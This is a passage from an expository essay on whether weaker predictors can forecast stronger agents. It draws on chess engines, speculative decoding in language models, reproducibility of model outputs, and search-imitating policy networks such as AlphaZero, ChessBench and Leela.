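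| Engine moves allowed per game | At random moments | When the gain passes a threshold | When waiting looks no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

Under the threshold rule, the strong engine estimated White's expected score after its own move and after a typical 1500 player's move. It intervened if the difference was large enough, at least 0.205 for a single intervention. The rule in the last column compared the gain from intervening immediately with the best predicted gain from waiting. None of the rules led to an intervention in the first five moves.

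Four well-timed engine moves raised White's score from 0.515 to 0.907, a gain of about 385 Elo points and almost the same gap as in the worked example. White chose the rest of its moves unaided. In a forty-move game, that means a player choosing nine moves in ten at 1500 level scored like one rated nearly 1900. Most of the benefit came from the timing, since five engine moves at random moments added only 0.07, while one well-timed move added 0.19.

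The performance difference lemma also holds with the players exchanged. The gap in score then equals the total value of the agent's moves over its games, where a move's value is how much it would help a weaker player who received that one move and then played on alone. If no move were worth more than 0.05, the predictor would have to mispredict eight moves a game, even if it were only watching the agent play. Keren's thresholds suggest that this condition is far from true at club level, where moves worth more than 0.2 are common enough to raise the average by 0.14. A predictor of this strength can therefore be some 400 points weaker than an agent and still disagree with it only a few times a game.

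The experiment measured the effect of help and did not test forecasting. At reduced strength, Stockfish picks among moves partly at random. After ten moves, nearly all of 100,000 test games had reached different positions, so no observer could have reliably predicted even the unassisted moves. The experiment also overstates what people would gain. Keren compared the engine with human players rated 1500 to 1520 on the website Lichess and found that the humans were worse at turning a good position into a win. When White's expected score was 0.75 after thirty moves, the engine averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Keren subtracts about 0.08 to allow for this and estimates an expected score of around 0.63 for a human player who gets help on one well-timed move. No people played with assistance.

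A forecaster that is right 36 times out of 40 doesn't know which four forecasts are wrong. If it did, it could spend its time on those positions, or ask for help there, as Keren's White player in effect did. The wrong forecasts tend to look like the correct ones, because the weaker player's mistakes are usually moves that seemed fine.

### Drafting for a larger language model

AI developers already speed up large language models with weak predictors that are often right. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a large model has to run in full for each. In speculative decoding, a much smaller and faster model drafts the next few tokens, say four. The large model then checks all four in a single run, which takes about as long as writing one token itself. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token with its own choice and discards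 the rest. The small model then starts drafting again from that point.

The acceptance rule is simplest when the large model always writes the word it rates most probable. The checker accepts a drafted word only if it is that word. The acceptance rate is then a move-matching rate, because it measures how often the small model exactly predicts the large model's next word.

Usually, however, the large model draws its next word at random according to its probabilities, and the rule for accepting words must preserve those probabilities. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for word x and q(x) the small model's. The small model draws a word from q, and the checker accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, the replacement comes from the words for which p(x) is greater than q(x), with probability proportional to p(x) − q(x).

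For example, suppose the large model gives "river" a probability of 0.7, "stream" 0.2 and "canal" 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The checker always accepts "river" and "canal", but it accepts "stream" only half the time, because the small model proposes it twice as often as the large model would. The checker therefore rejects 20% of proposals and always replaces them with "river", the only word to which the small model gave too low a probability. "River" comes out with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, "stream" with 0.2 and "canal" with 0.1, exactly matching the large model's probabilities.

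The acceptance rate in this example is 80%. In general it is the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all words, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities overlap. When words are drawn at random, this rate can be far higher than the rate at which the small model predicts the large model's exact word. If the small model had exactly the same probabilities as the large one, the checker would accept every draft, but two independent draws from those probabilities would agree only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

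The average number of words produced per run of the large model rises quickly with the acceptance rate. If the checker accepts each drafted word with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model drafts k words at a time, each run of the large model yields (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a) words on average. With four drafted words, this is about 1.9 words at an acceptance rate of 50% and about 3.4 at 80%. Acceptance rates depend on the pair of models and on the text, and repetitive code is usually easier to draft than open-ended prose.

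An 80% acceptance rate doesn't mean the small model is 80% as able as the large one. Every draft continues a text that the large model has already corrected, so the rate measures how well the small model predicts the large model's next words from there. On its own, the small model would have to continue from its own mistakes. Even if it matched the large model on 95% of words, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of getting through a 200-word answer without a correction. It might still write a different answer that is also right.

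Much of any text is also as predictable as a forced recapture. Grammar determines many words, and others repeat a name from the question or finish a stock phrase. In the solution to a mathematics problem, a few words or digits, such as the word "add" or "multiply", may decide whether the answer is right.

The earlier bound applies here under either acceptance rule, because the two models' texts can diverge only where the checker rejects a word. Suppose the large model answers 90% of a set of problems correctly, the small one answers 50% correctly, and the answers run to 200 words. The checker must then reject at least 0.4/200, or 0.2%, of the drafted words. It could therefore accept 99.8% of them even though the small model fails on half of the problems.

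## Can one predict a smarter agent by running a copy of it?

A patient person who had Deep Blue's code could work out its next move on paper. An Arbital reader who raised this wasn't sure it was more than a minor philosophical point. But the example contradicts Vinge's Principle as people usually word it, because this person could be a poor chess player and still predict every move.

The obstacle to running Deep Blue by hand is the amount of work. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, or at least 18 billion in three minutes. Someone who generated and scored one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 34,000 years to find a single move. They would also have to make almost no errors, because one miscopied score could change the result. But they would not need any insight into chess. Vinge's high-speed dog would never reach a human insight because it would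 still think like a dog, whereas a person with paper can follow written instructions for a method they could never have invented.

### The principle with a budget

Arbital's phrase "without machine aid" rules out one kind of help, but time and computing power matter just as much, so a fuller version includes them. Let the budget R be the time per move, computing power and outside aids available to the predictor, and let V(R) be the best average score it can get on that budget by any method. Vinge's Principle then becomes the claim that if V(R) is lower than the agent's score, the predictor cannot, on budget R, name the agent's move in every position. If it could, it could play those moves and score as well as the agent.

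With three minutes a move and no aids, an amateur's V(R) is far below Deep Blue's score, so the amateur must mispredict some of Deep Blue's moves. If the same amateur had 34,000 years a move, the code and enough paper, V(R) would be at least as high as Deep Blue's score, and the principle would not rule out predicting every move. On this version of the principle, one agent is smarter than another only relative to a given budget of time and aids.

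The predictor can also have more computing power than the agent. An engineer with a computer a thousand times as fast as Deep Blue could compute its next move in about a fifth of a second. That engineer would no longer lose to Deep Blue, because the time left over would allow a much deeper search than Deep Blue's.

### What an exact copy needs

Predicting an agent's next action by running a copy requires the agent's program, the inputs it will receive, any random choices it will make, and enough computing power for the copy to finish first. For a neural network, the program includes the weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the network responds to any input.

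Hydari and Iqbal (2026) prove in *The Token Not Taken* that a copy of a language model will reproduce its output if the program, inputs and random choices are the same and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Suppose two copies have the same weights, the same text so far and random number generators in the same state. They compute the same probabilities for the next token and draw the same random number, so they write the same token. Their texts are then still identical and their generators are still in the same state as each other, so every later token matches too.

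Software usually calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a predictor who has the seed can reproduce every draw. Without the seed, even a perfect copy gives only the probability of each action. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-service agent looks up an order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a human with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and refuses with probability 0.019. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths and takes the action whose interval contains the random number. A draw of 0.70 falls between 0.637 and 0.839, so the agent passes the case to a human. A predictor with the copy but not the draw should guess that the agent will look up the order, and will be right 64% of the time.

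A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these odds. At half the temperature, the same guess would be right 87% of the time, and at double the temperature, only 45%. A more intelligent predictor could not do better, because the weights contain no information about the draw.

A copy must also finish before the agent moves. If both receive the position at the same moment on identical computers, they will finish together, which is too late for a forecast. The predictor needs a faster machine, or else the agent has to wait, as it would if its developers made it pause for approval before each action. But a program that searches until its time runs out will look deeper on a faster machine and may choose a different move, so the copy must stop where the original would have stopped.

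### Do current AI systems repeat themselves?

A language model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where it always writes the token it assigns the highest probability and nothing is drawn at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one input through the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

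The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), a server processes several users' requests together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues a different text.

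Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations to give the same result for any batch size. Its 1,000 test runs then produced identical outputs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version, which also reproduces randomly sampled outputs if the user supplies the seed.

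*LLM-42* (2026) uses a method similar to speculative decoding. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, recalculates them deterministically, and goes back to correct any that differ. It does this only for requests that need exact repetition. When one request in eleven did, the system ran within 3% of its normal speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem", and *LLM-42*'s results support that for a single model on fixed hardware.

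Changing the hardware brings some of the differences back. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a test by the makers of a commercial service in which two computers with the same type of chip gave identical results in all 10,000 runs. Between two types of chip, the scores used to compute the probabilities differed by about one part in ten million. Differences that small rarely change a given token, but they are more likely to change at least one in a long answer.

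Karvonen and colleagues measured how often such changes happen. They gave a second computer the same weights and seed and had it predict each token of a text the first computer had already written. It was right more than 98% of the time, but it made each prediction from the first computer's actual text, as a chess spectator guesses each move from the actual position. If the rate were exactly 98% and errors were independent, a copy writing its own 200-token answer would have only about a 2% chance of matching the original throughout.

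All of this assumes that the predictor has the weights. Most people use the leading models through a company's servers, where even repeating a request is an imperfect test of what the model will do. Microsoft's developer guide *reproducible output* warns that responses may vary even when the seed and the recorded server configuration are the same. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) points out that a team using a hosted model cannot hold the service constant, because the company can change the software or the routing behind the model's name at any time.

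### Agents that act over many steps

Small differences matter more when a model controls tools. A program carries out each action the model outputs, such as a database search, and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. One changed token can therefore lead to a different search, different results and a different plan.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six combinations of model and surrounding program on a standard set of software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points.

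Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in more depth, asking AI agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under the same settings. The scores of one pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the six pairings' averages lay within 0.0095 of each other. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from differences between the programs the agents wrote.

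Agents' results can be far more repeatable than this. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a simulated computer desktop five times each. It got full marks every time on 40 tasks and never on five, so only the other five were uncertain. By contrast, in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. The reported pass rates imply it passed the other 12 about two times in five. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since Astra could complete nearly all of the ones it was given.

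An agent can get the same score twice by taking different actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates outcome consistency (whether an agent succeeds each time) from trajectory consistency (whether it takes similar steps). A second copy of Astra would have been a good guide to which desktop tasks Astra would complete, but these scores don't show whether the copy would have predicted Astra's next click.

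### Inputs that nobody has yet

An agent in the world also responds to events that happen after the predictor starts the copy. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing a random seed does not stop a webpage or database from changing, or a connection from failing. People's replies are harder still to supply. Even a perfect copy could not have predicted Deep Blue's next game against Kasparov without Kasparov's moves. If the agent's environment includes the predictor and reacts to the forecast, the copy also has to simulate its own result.

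A copy can still answer conditional questions, such as what Deep Blue would play if Kasparov moved his bishop. That may be enough in a narrow setting such as a chess game, where a player with a copy of Deep Blue can wait until Kasparov has moved and then ask about that position. But a developer who wants to know in advance how an AI system will behave in every situation would have to ask about all of them. By Hydari and Iqbal's figures, a message of only twenty tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 forms.

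Replaying a past action is much easier than predicting a future one, because the inputs are already known and the developers don't also have to predict what the agent will encounter. If they kept a full record of what the agent read, including the results its tools returned, they can feed the record to a copy and get the same action again, or nearly so. Hydari and Iqbal recommend such replays for finding the cause of a failure.

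### Who holds the competence?

A weak player with a fast copy of Deep Blue can predict its move in any position by running the copy. On one view, the player and the copy together are as good at chess as Deep Blue. The version of Vinge's Principle with a budget counts the copy as an aid, so the principle still holds. On the other view, the player has made exact predictions without understanding anything, so prediction doesn't require intelligence. The dispute resembles the one over John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following a program doesn't amount to understanding, and some of his critics replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese.

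Like Derren Brown's relay, the copy shows that a person can predict an agent without personally being as smart as it is. But having the copy is different from understanding the play. To find out what Deep Blue would do if a pawn stood one square further on, the player has to run the copy again. A grandmaster who sees that a move is meant to open a line against the king can often answer a dozen such questions at once, though sometimes wrongly. The player also learns only what Deep Blue would do, and can't tell whether a strange move is a blunder without playing the game out.

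A copy is of limited use to people who oversee an AI system more capable than themselves. It shows them what the system would do in a particular situation, but they must still judge that action or simulate its consequences. If they wanted the prediction to decide whether the system was safe to run, they would have to run it first, though perhaps somewhere it could do less harm.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, uses "Vingean agency" for the way Alice looks to Bob when she knows everything he knows and more. Bob can't work out her actions, so he can only ask what would serve her goals. If Bob becomes able to calculate what Alice will do, this kind of agency disappears. A commenter on Demski's essay connected the idea with a mathematical definition of agency that accounts for the amount of computation used. Under that definition, a system can be an agent to an observer who is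 short of computing power but not to one who has plenty. Competence measured by results doesn't disappear, because Deep Blue beats the same opponents whether the spectators see a cunning player or a list of instructions. An observer who can calculate its moves just no longer needs to reason from its goals.

### Shortcuts

A predictor may not need to repeat all of the agent's work. In the small game above, White's move A leads to +3 or −1, B leads to 0 or +1, and Black chooses the reply. A predictor that reads both replies to B knows that B is worth 0. If it then reads the −1 after A, it knows that A is worth at most −1 and can stop, having found White's move from three positions instead of four. Chess programs, including Deep Blue, use this method, which is called alpha-beta pruning. With forty legal moves per turn and a search of two moves for each side, it can in the best case reduce the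 number of final positions examined from 2.56 million to 3,199 without changing the value of the best move.

Theorems in computer science show that no general method can find a program's result much faster than running it, but they allow for shortcuts in particular cases. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process with no shortcut computationally irreducible. To know its state after a million steps, one must go through all million. Yampolskiy mentions this idea alongside his argument that people cannot foresee a superintelligent system's decisions. But irreducibility applies equally to every predictor, however intelligent, and can occur in processes that pursue no goal, so it doesn't depend on one party being smarter than another.

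The usual examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a new value for each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether one could predict these automata while ignoring some of the detail. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that correctly updated the block values. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

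Rule 146 shows what such a description leaves out. A cell becomes 1 if the pattern around it is 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The results look random, but three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row at the step before, and any longer run of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. So a run of 101 ones will be a run of 21 after forty steps, whatever the cells around it do. Israeli and Goldenfeld captured this by grouping cells into blocks of three and giving a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks follow the much simpler rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbors are 1. A predictor can use rule 128 to foresee what happens to the long runs, but not what happens in the random-looking patches between them.

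Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld consider rule 110 irreducible because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Their simple prediction for rule 110 is correct but nearly useless. The pattern 01010 never appears after the first step, so a description that tracks only that pattern is blank from then on. *Prediction* (2010) overstates this result when it cites the work as showing that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable.

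The 2010 paper has a better example, the air in an office. A molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet anyone can forecast that the air will stay spread through the room. A forecast that Deep Blue will win similarly predicts the result without the moves. But such forecasts are possible only if a description that leaves out the detail exists and someone finds it. Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to find one for sixteen rules and couldn't tell whether they lacked computing power or whether there was nothing to find. The overseers of an AI system in an unfamiliar domain may not know which features of its behavior they could safely ignore.

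### How authors write characters cleverer than themselves

Novelists have no copy of a clever character to run, so they work out the character's actions largely by taking more time than the character has. An officer in a novel may plan a battle in one minute, while the author spends two working weeks (4,800 minutes) on the plan, with sketches and a dozen revisions. The officer then seems to think thousands of times as fast as the author. The Writing Excuses podcast episode *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are* recommends this method and suggests borrowing knowledge from experts. It also mentions an easier method, which is to have the other characters react as if this one were very smart.

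Another common technique is to start from the solution. One answer in *How does one write a character smarter than oneself?*, a discussion on a writers' forum, recommends inventing the crime first and writing the story backward from its discovery. This helps because many problems are easier to make than to solve. For example, an author who wants a detective to break a code in a second can multiply 71 by 97 and have the villain leave the number 6,887, which the detective must then factor.

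Deep Blue's code contains a method for finding strong moves, so a person who follows it by hand for long enough will get them. Authors who write about smarter characters have no such code to follow, even with unlimited time. More years on the story of an amplified human would have given Vinge only more of his own ideas.

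## How well does a network trained to predict a search play?

A person who works through Deep Blue's code has to repeat its search for every move, but a neural network can learn to skip the search. Engineers train it on many positions paired with the moves a search chose, until it can name a likely choice directly from the position in a few thousandths of a second. Researchers call a network that ranks moves this way a policy network.

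A policy network that plays worse than the search must sometimes predict the wrong move. Researchers have measured both how often these networks predict the search's move and how well they play, so we can see how closely prediction accuracy and playing strength are related.

### How a search trains a network

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced a training method called expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A fast network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate the choices of a stronger but slower tree search, the "expert". The expert then uses the apprentice's suggestions to decide which moves to examine, which improves its search and gives the apprentice better choices to imitate.

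DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and for AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The program starts with a network that has random weights and plays against itself, choosing its moves by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Deep Blue's search considered every legal move, but this one relies on the network to choose where to look. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the expected score. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves to a position it has not examined yet, takes the network's estimate for that position, and updates the average score of every move along the line. At each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

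Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average score found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. After 100 tries, the search has tried A 70 times, B 25 times and C 5 times, with average scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.20. With c = 1, the formula gives 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/71 = 0.58 for A, 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/26 = 0.67 for B, and 0.37 for C, so the search tries B next. The part of the formula that depends on the network shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the average scores gradually count for more. After 600 tries, the totals might be 150 for A, 420 for B and 30 for C. The program then plays B, although the network alone would have played A.

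The totals also become a training example. As shares π(a), they are 25%, 70% and 5%. Training moves the network's probabilities p(a) toward these shares by reducing −Σ π(a) ln p(a), which starts at 1.09 in this example and can't go below 0.75, its value when the probabilities equal the shares. The network also learns to predict each game's result, which improves its estimates of the expected score. Because the same weights handle every position, one example also changes the network's choices in similar positions.

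The network learns to predict a stronger player, which consists of the network itself plus several hundred further evaluations. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search as a step that improves on the network's policy by looking several moves ahead, and the whole loop as "a cycle of mutual improvement". Each round strengthens both the network and the search that uses it. If the network matched the search in every position, the search would add nothing and the loop would stop producing improvements. In practice, strength levels off while the search is still much stronger than the network.

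### Predicting people and predicting a search in Go

In a 2016 paper, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year. They first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen before, while the best result from other research groups was 44.4%. Silver and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes and found that small gains in accuracy came with large gains in playing strength.

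Silver and colleagues then let the network improve by playing against itself, with winning as the only goal. The new version beat the old one in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulated games per move. A network without search can therefore beat a program that searches, if the search is weak enough. However, the complete AlphaGo played better when the old version proposed the moves for its search. They suggested that this was because people's choices spread over several promising moves, while a network trained to win concentrates on one.

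AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, trained without human games. For comparison, its developers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first day of training. The self-taught network was learning to predict the moves of its own search, which soon played better than the experts. A network's high move-matching rate is therefore a sign of strength only if the player it matches is strong.

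The developers rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5185 Elo with its search and 3055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The network was still a good player by human standards, since the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3144 on the same scale.

### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can learn to predict the results of a search when it has enough examples. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion action-values, which are Stockfish's estimates of the percentage chance of winning after a given move. They released the data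 as ChessBench.

They used it to train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. Each transformer receives a position and a move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges the action-value falls into. To choose a move, the program runs the transformer on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value.

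Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. The programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, each run with and without search. The versions with search made 400 tries per move.

| Program | One evaluation of the position | One evaluation per legal move | With full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
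| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270-million transformer | not tested | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its source of training data) |

By the Elo formula, these gaps mean that the largest transformer would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against the Stockfish that produced its training data. Over the same number of games, Leela's policy network would score 3.7 against Leela with search, and AlphaZero's would score 1.8 against AlphaZero with search. The programs in the middle column evaluate the position after every legal move, which amounts to a search one move deep, although Ruoss and colleagues describe them as searchless. AlphaZero gained 215 Elo points from this, and Leela gained 126.

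The transformer was weaker than Stockfish but faster. It took 57 milliseconds per move on average, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds to evaluate all of the legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues' method makes Stockfish spend as long on hopeless moves as on good ones. When Stockfish could divide the 1.5 seconds unevenly among the moves, it played better, reaching 2935 Elo.

Larger transformers played better, with ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 for the three sizes. Doubling the size from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether even larger networks would close the gap or whether closing it would take a different design.

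Memory alone can't explain the transformers' skill. The largest one solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with a known winning sequence. Only 1.33% of the starting positions appear in the training data. AlphaZero with search solved just 0.2 percentage points more (95.6%) but was 171 Elo points ahead in the tournament, so puzzles make the transformer look better at whole games than it is.

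The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Chess masters who analyzed the games found another likely reason for the gap. Most losses to programs resulted from a single tactical blunder that the opponent punished, whereas people often miss such chances. A predictor that is usually right can lose in this way to the player it predicts, as the earlier calculation of minimum error rates suggested.

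The program also needed some help from Stockfish when playing on Lichess. The transformer puts every certain win in its highest range, so it doesn't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, and it sometimes made aimless moves without finishing the game. When all of its top five moves had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the researchers confirmed this with Stockfish and then used Stockfish's choice among them.

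### Similar accuracy, unequal strength

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three ways of training the 9-million-parameter network on a smaller set of one million games. One version learned the value of every legal move, as above. Another learned only the value of each position. The third, trained by behavior cloning, learned only which move Stockfish rated best. The table shows how often each version chose Stockfish's move in new positions, how many puzzles it solved, and its Elo rating relative to the behavior-cloned version.

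| What the network learned | Stockfish's move named | Puzzles solved | Elo after training on the same games | Elo after training on the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The network that learned the value of every move had about thirty times as many examples from the same games as the other two, because each position has about thirty legal moves. When the researchers gave all three versions 40 million examples each, it no longer outperformed the position-value network, but both still outperformed the cloned network.

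The position-value network and the cloned network trained on almost the same number of examples and chose Stockfish's move almost equally often. Over forty moves, the position-value network would disagree with Stockfish 16.6 times on average and the cloned network 17.3 times. Yet the position-value network is rated 257 Elo points higher, which means it would score about 81% against the cloned network. Less than one extra disagreement per game is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the cloned network's moves are probably also worse on average when it disagrees with Stockfish.

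This is plausible given how each network was trained. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 71%, 70% and 20%. Behavior cloning trains a network only on which move is best, so it penalizes the second and third moves equally, even though the second lowers the winning chances by 1 percentage point and the third by 51. A network that has learned values may easily confuse 71% with 70%, but it would have to make a huge error to prefer the 20% move. The move-matching rate also counts all wrong moves equally, so it can't show this difference.

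Puzzles magnify small differences in how well networks play the hardest positions, because usually only one move works at each step and the network must find the whole sequence. A network that finds each move of a three-move solution with 90% probability solves 73% of such puzzles, while one that does so with 85% probability solves 61%.

Ruoss and colleagues think the discarded information is the main reason cloning did worse. They suspect that training a network on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would make up most of the difference, but they didn't test this. Leela's policy networks are trained on the share of the search's tries that each move received. In the ChessBench tournament, Leela's policy network was about as strong as the largest transformer with a single evaluation per move. That fits their explanation, though the two programs also differ in design and training data.

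### Leela's transformers

Leela's developers have since switched from convolutional networks, an older design that AlphaZero used, to transformers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer with 243 million parameters, trained on games that an earlier version of Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Without search, the transformer reached 2347 Elo, or 2385 when it evaluated every legal move, on a scale where DeepMind's largest transformer scores 2299.

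In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved the design again with a 191-million-parameter network that reached 2374 Elo with a single evaluation and 2466 with one per legal move. It became stronger than the network that produced its training games because it learned from that network's searches, not its unaided choices. Whether a convolutional network or a transformer guided those searches made almost no difference in early experiments, and Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the search matters far more than the type of network inside it.

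They also trained much smaller networks that differed mainly in how they represent the relations between squares. Three of these, of nearly equal size, chose the same move as the search in 56.6%, 57.5% and 58.5% of positions, and their relative ratings were 0, 40 and 83 Elo. At this scale, each extra percentage point of accuracy corresponded to roughly 45 Elo. The relation is only approximate, since a fourth, smaller network matched the search in 57.0% of positions but was no stronger than the one at 56.6%.

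None of these networks could get close to 100% accuracy. Monroe and colleagues point out that Leela's games against itself include random choices and that many positions have several best moves. An accuracy near 58% therefore doesn't mean that the network misjudges 42% of positions.

A network that better predicted the search also made the search stronger. With the new transformer in place of a convolutional network of similar size, the complete Leela engine gained between 105 and 112 Elo points, depending on the time allowed. Without search, the transformer was 278 points stronger than the convolutional network. Leela engines with transformers beat Stockfish in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, a knockout tournament, and won two other events that each included about forty engines.

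### Where the gap stands in 2026

A network trained to predict a search may learn to play moves that it can't follow up correctly. A search might sacrifice a knight because it has found a forced win five moves deep. A network that correctly predicts the sacrifice but misses one of the later moves is left a knight down. It would do better to play a quieter move whose consequences it can handle.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, identify this mismatch and another one. The network trains on positions from the search's games, but reaches different positions when it plays alone. They removed both mismatches by training the transformer released by Leela's developers further on games it played against itself without search. Their best version gained only 16.6 ± 8 Elo points, and they warn that luck probably inflated this figure because they chose the best of many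 versions. The additional training lasted only about 2,000 steps, but the result still suggests that most of the gap comes from the search's extra computation and little from these mismatches.

In a separate experiment in the same study, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network for 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions alone. It then solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by 258 points and it scored 22% in 1,000 games against the original. The training had made it better at positions that contain a winning trick and worse at the other positions that make up a game.

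The original network's results on forced checkmates show what it loses by not searching. It solved 99.9% of positions with checkmate in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer checkmates require a player to consider more replies, and the network cannot spend more time on harder positions.

In 71% of the positions where the network chose the wrong move, it ranked the correct move second. Miłosz and colleagues cite research in which a smaller Leela network found the winning move in its middle layers, but its final layer replaced that move with a safer one. A network without an explicit search may therefore still do some calculation, and other research they cite found signs that such networks look ahead to future moves.

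Adding even a modest search to a network still produces a large gain. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows instructions about playing style, also tests another recent network, ChessLFM. A search three moves deep raised ChessLFM's rating from 1687 to 2001 and its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. In the same tests, DeepMind's three transformers had ratings between 2403 and 2584, far above their ratings in the original tournament, and the middle-sized one rated higher than the largest. Ratings from different groups of opponents are therefore not directly comparable.

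It is hard to say how good these networks are in human terms. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Leela's network as grandmaster strength using its policy alone, and reports that it won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues studied the same network and prefer to say "master". They note that none of these networks has played at the slow pace of classical tournaments, which would be needed to settle a claim of grandmaster strength.

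The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. These come from a separate rating list for chess engines, so the gap between them and 2374 does not measure how much search helps. But in every direct comparison above, a network trained on a search's choices played worse than that search.

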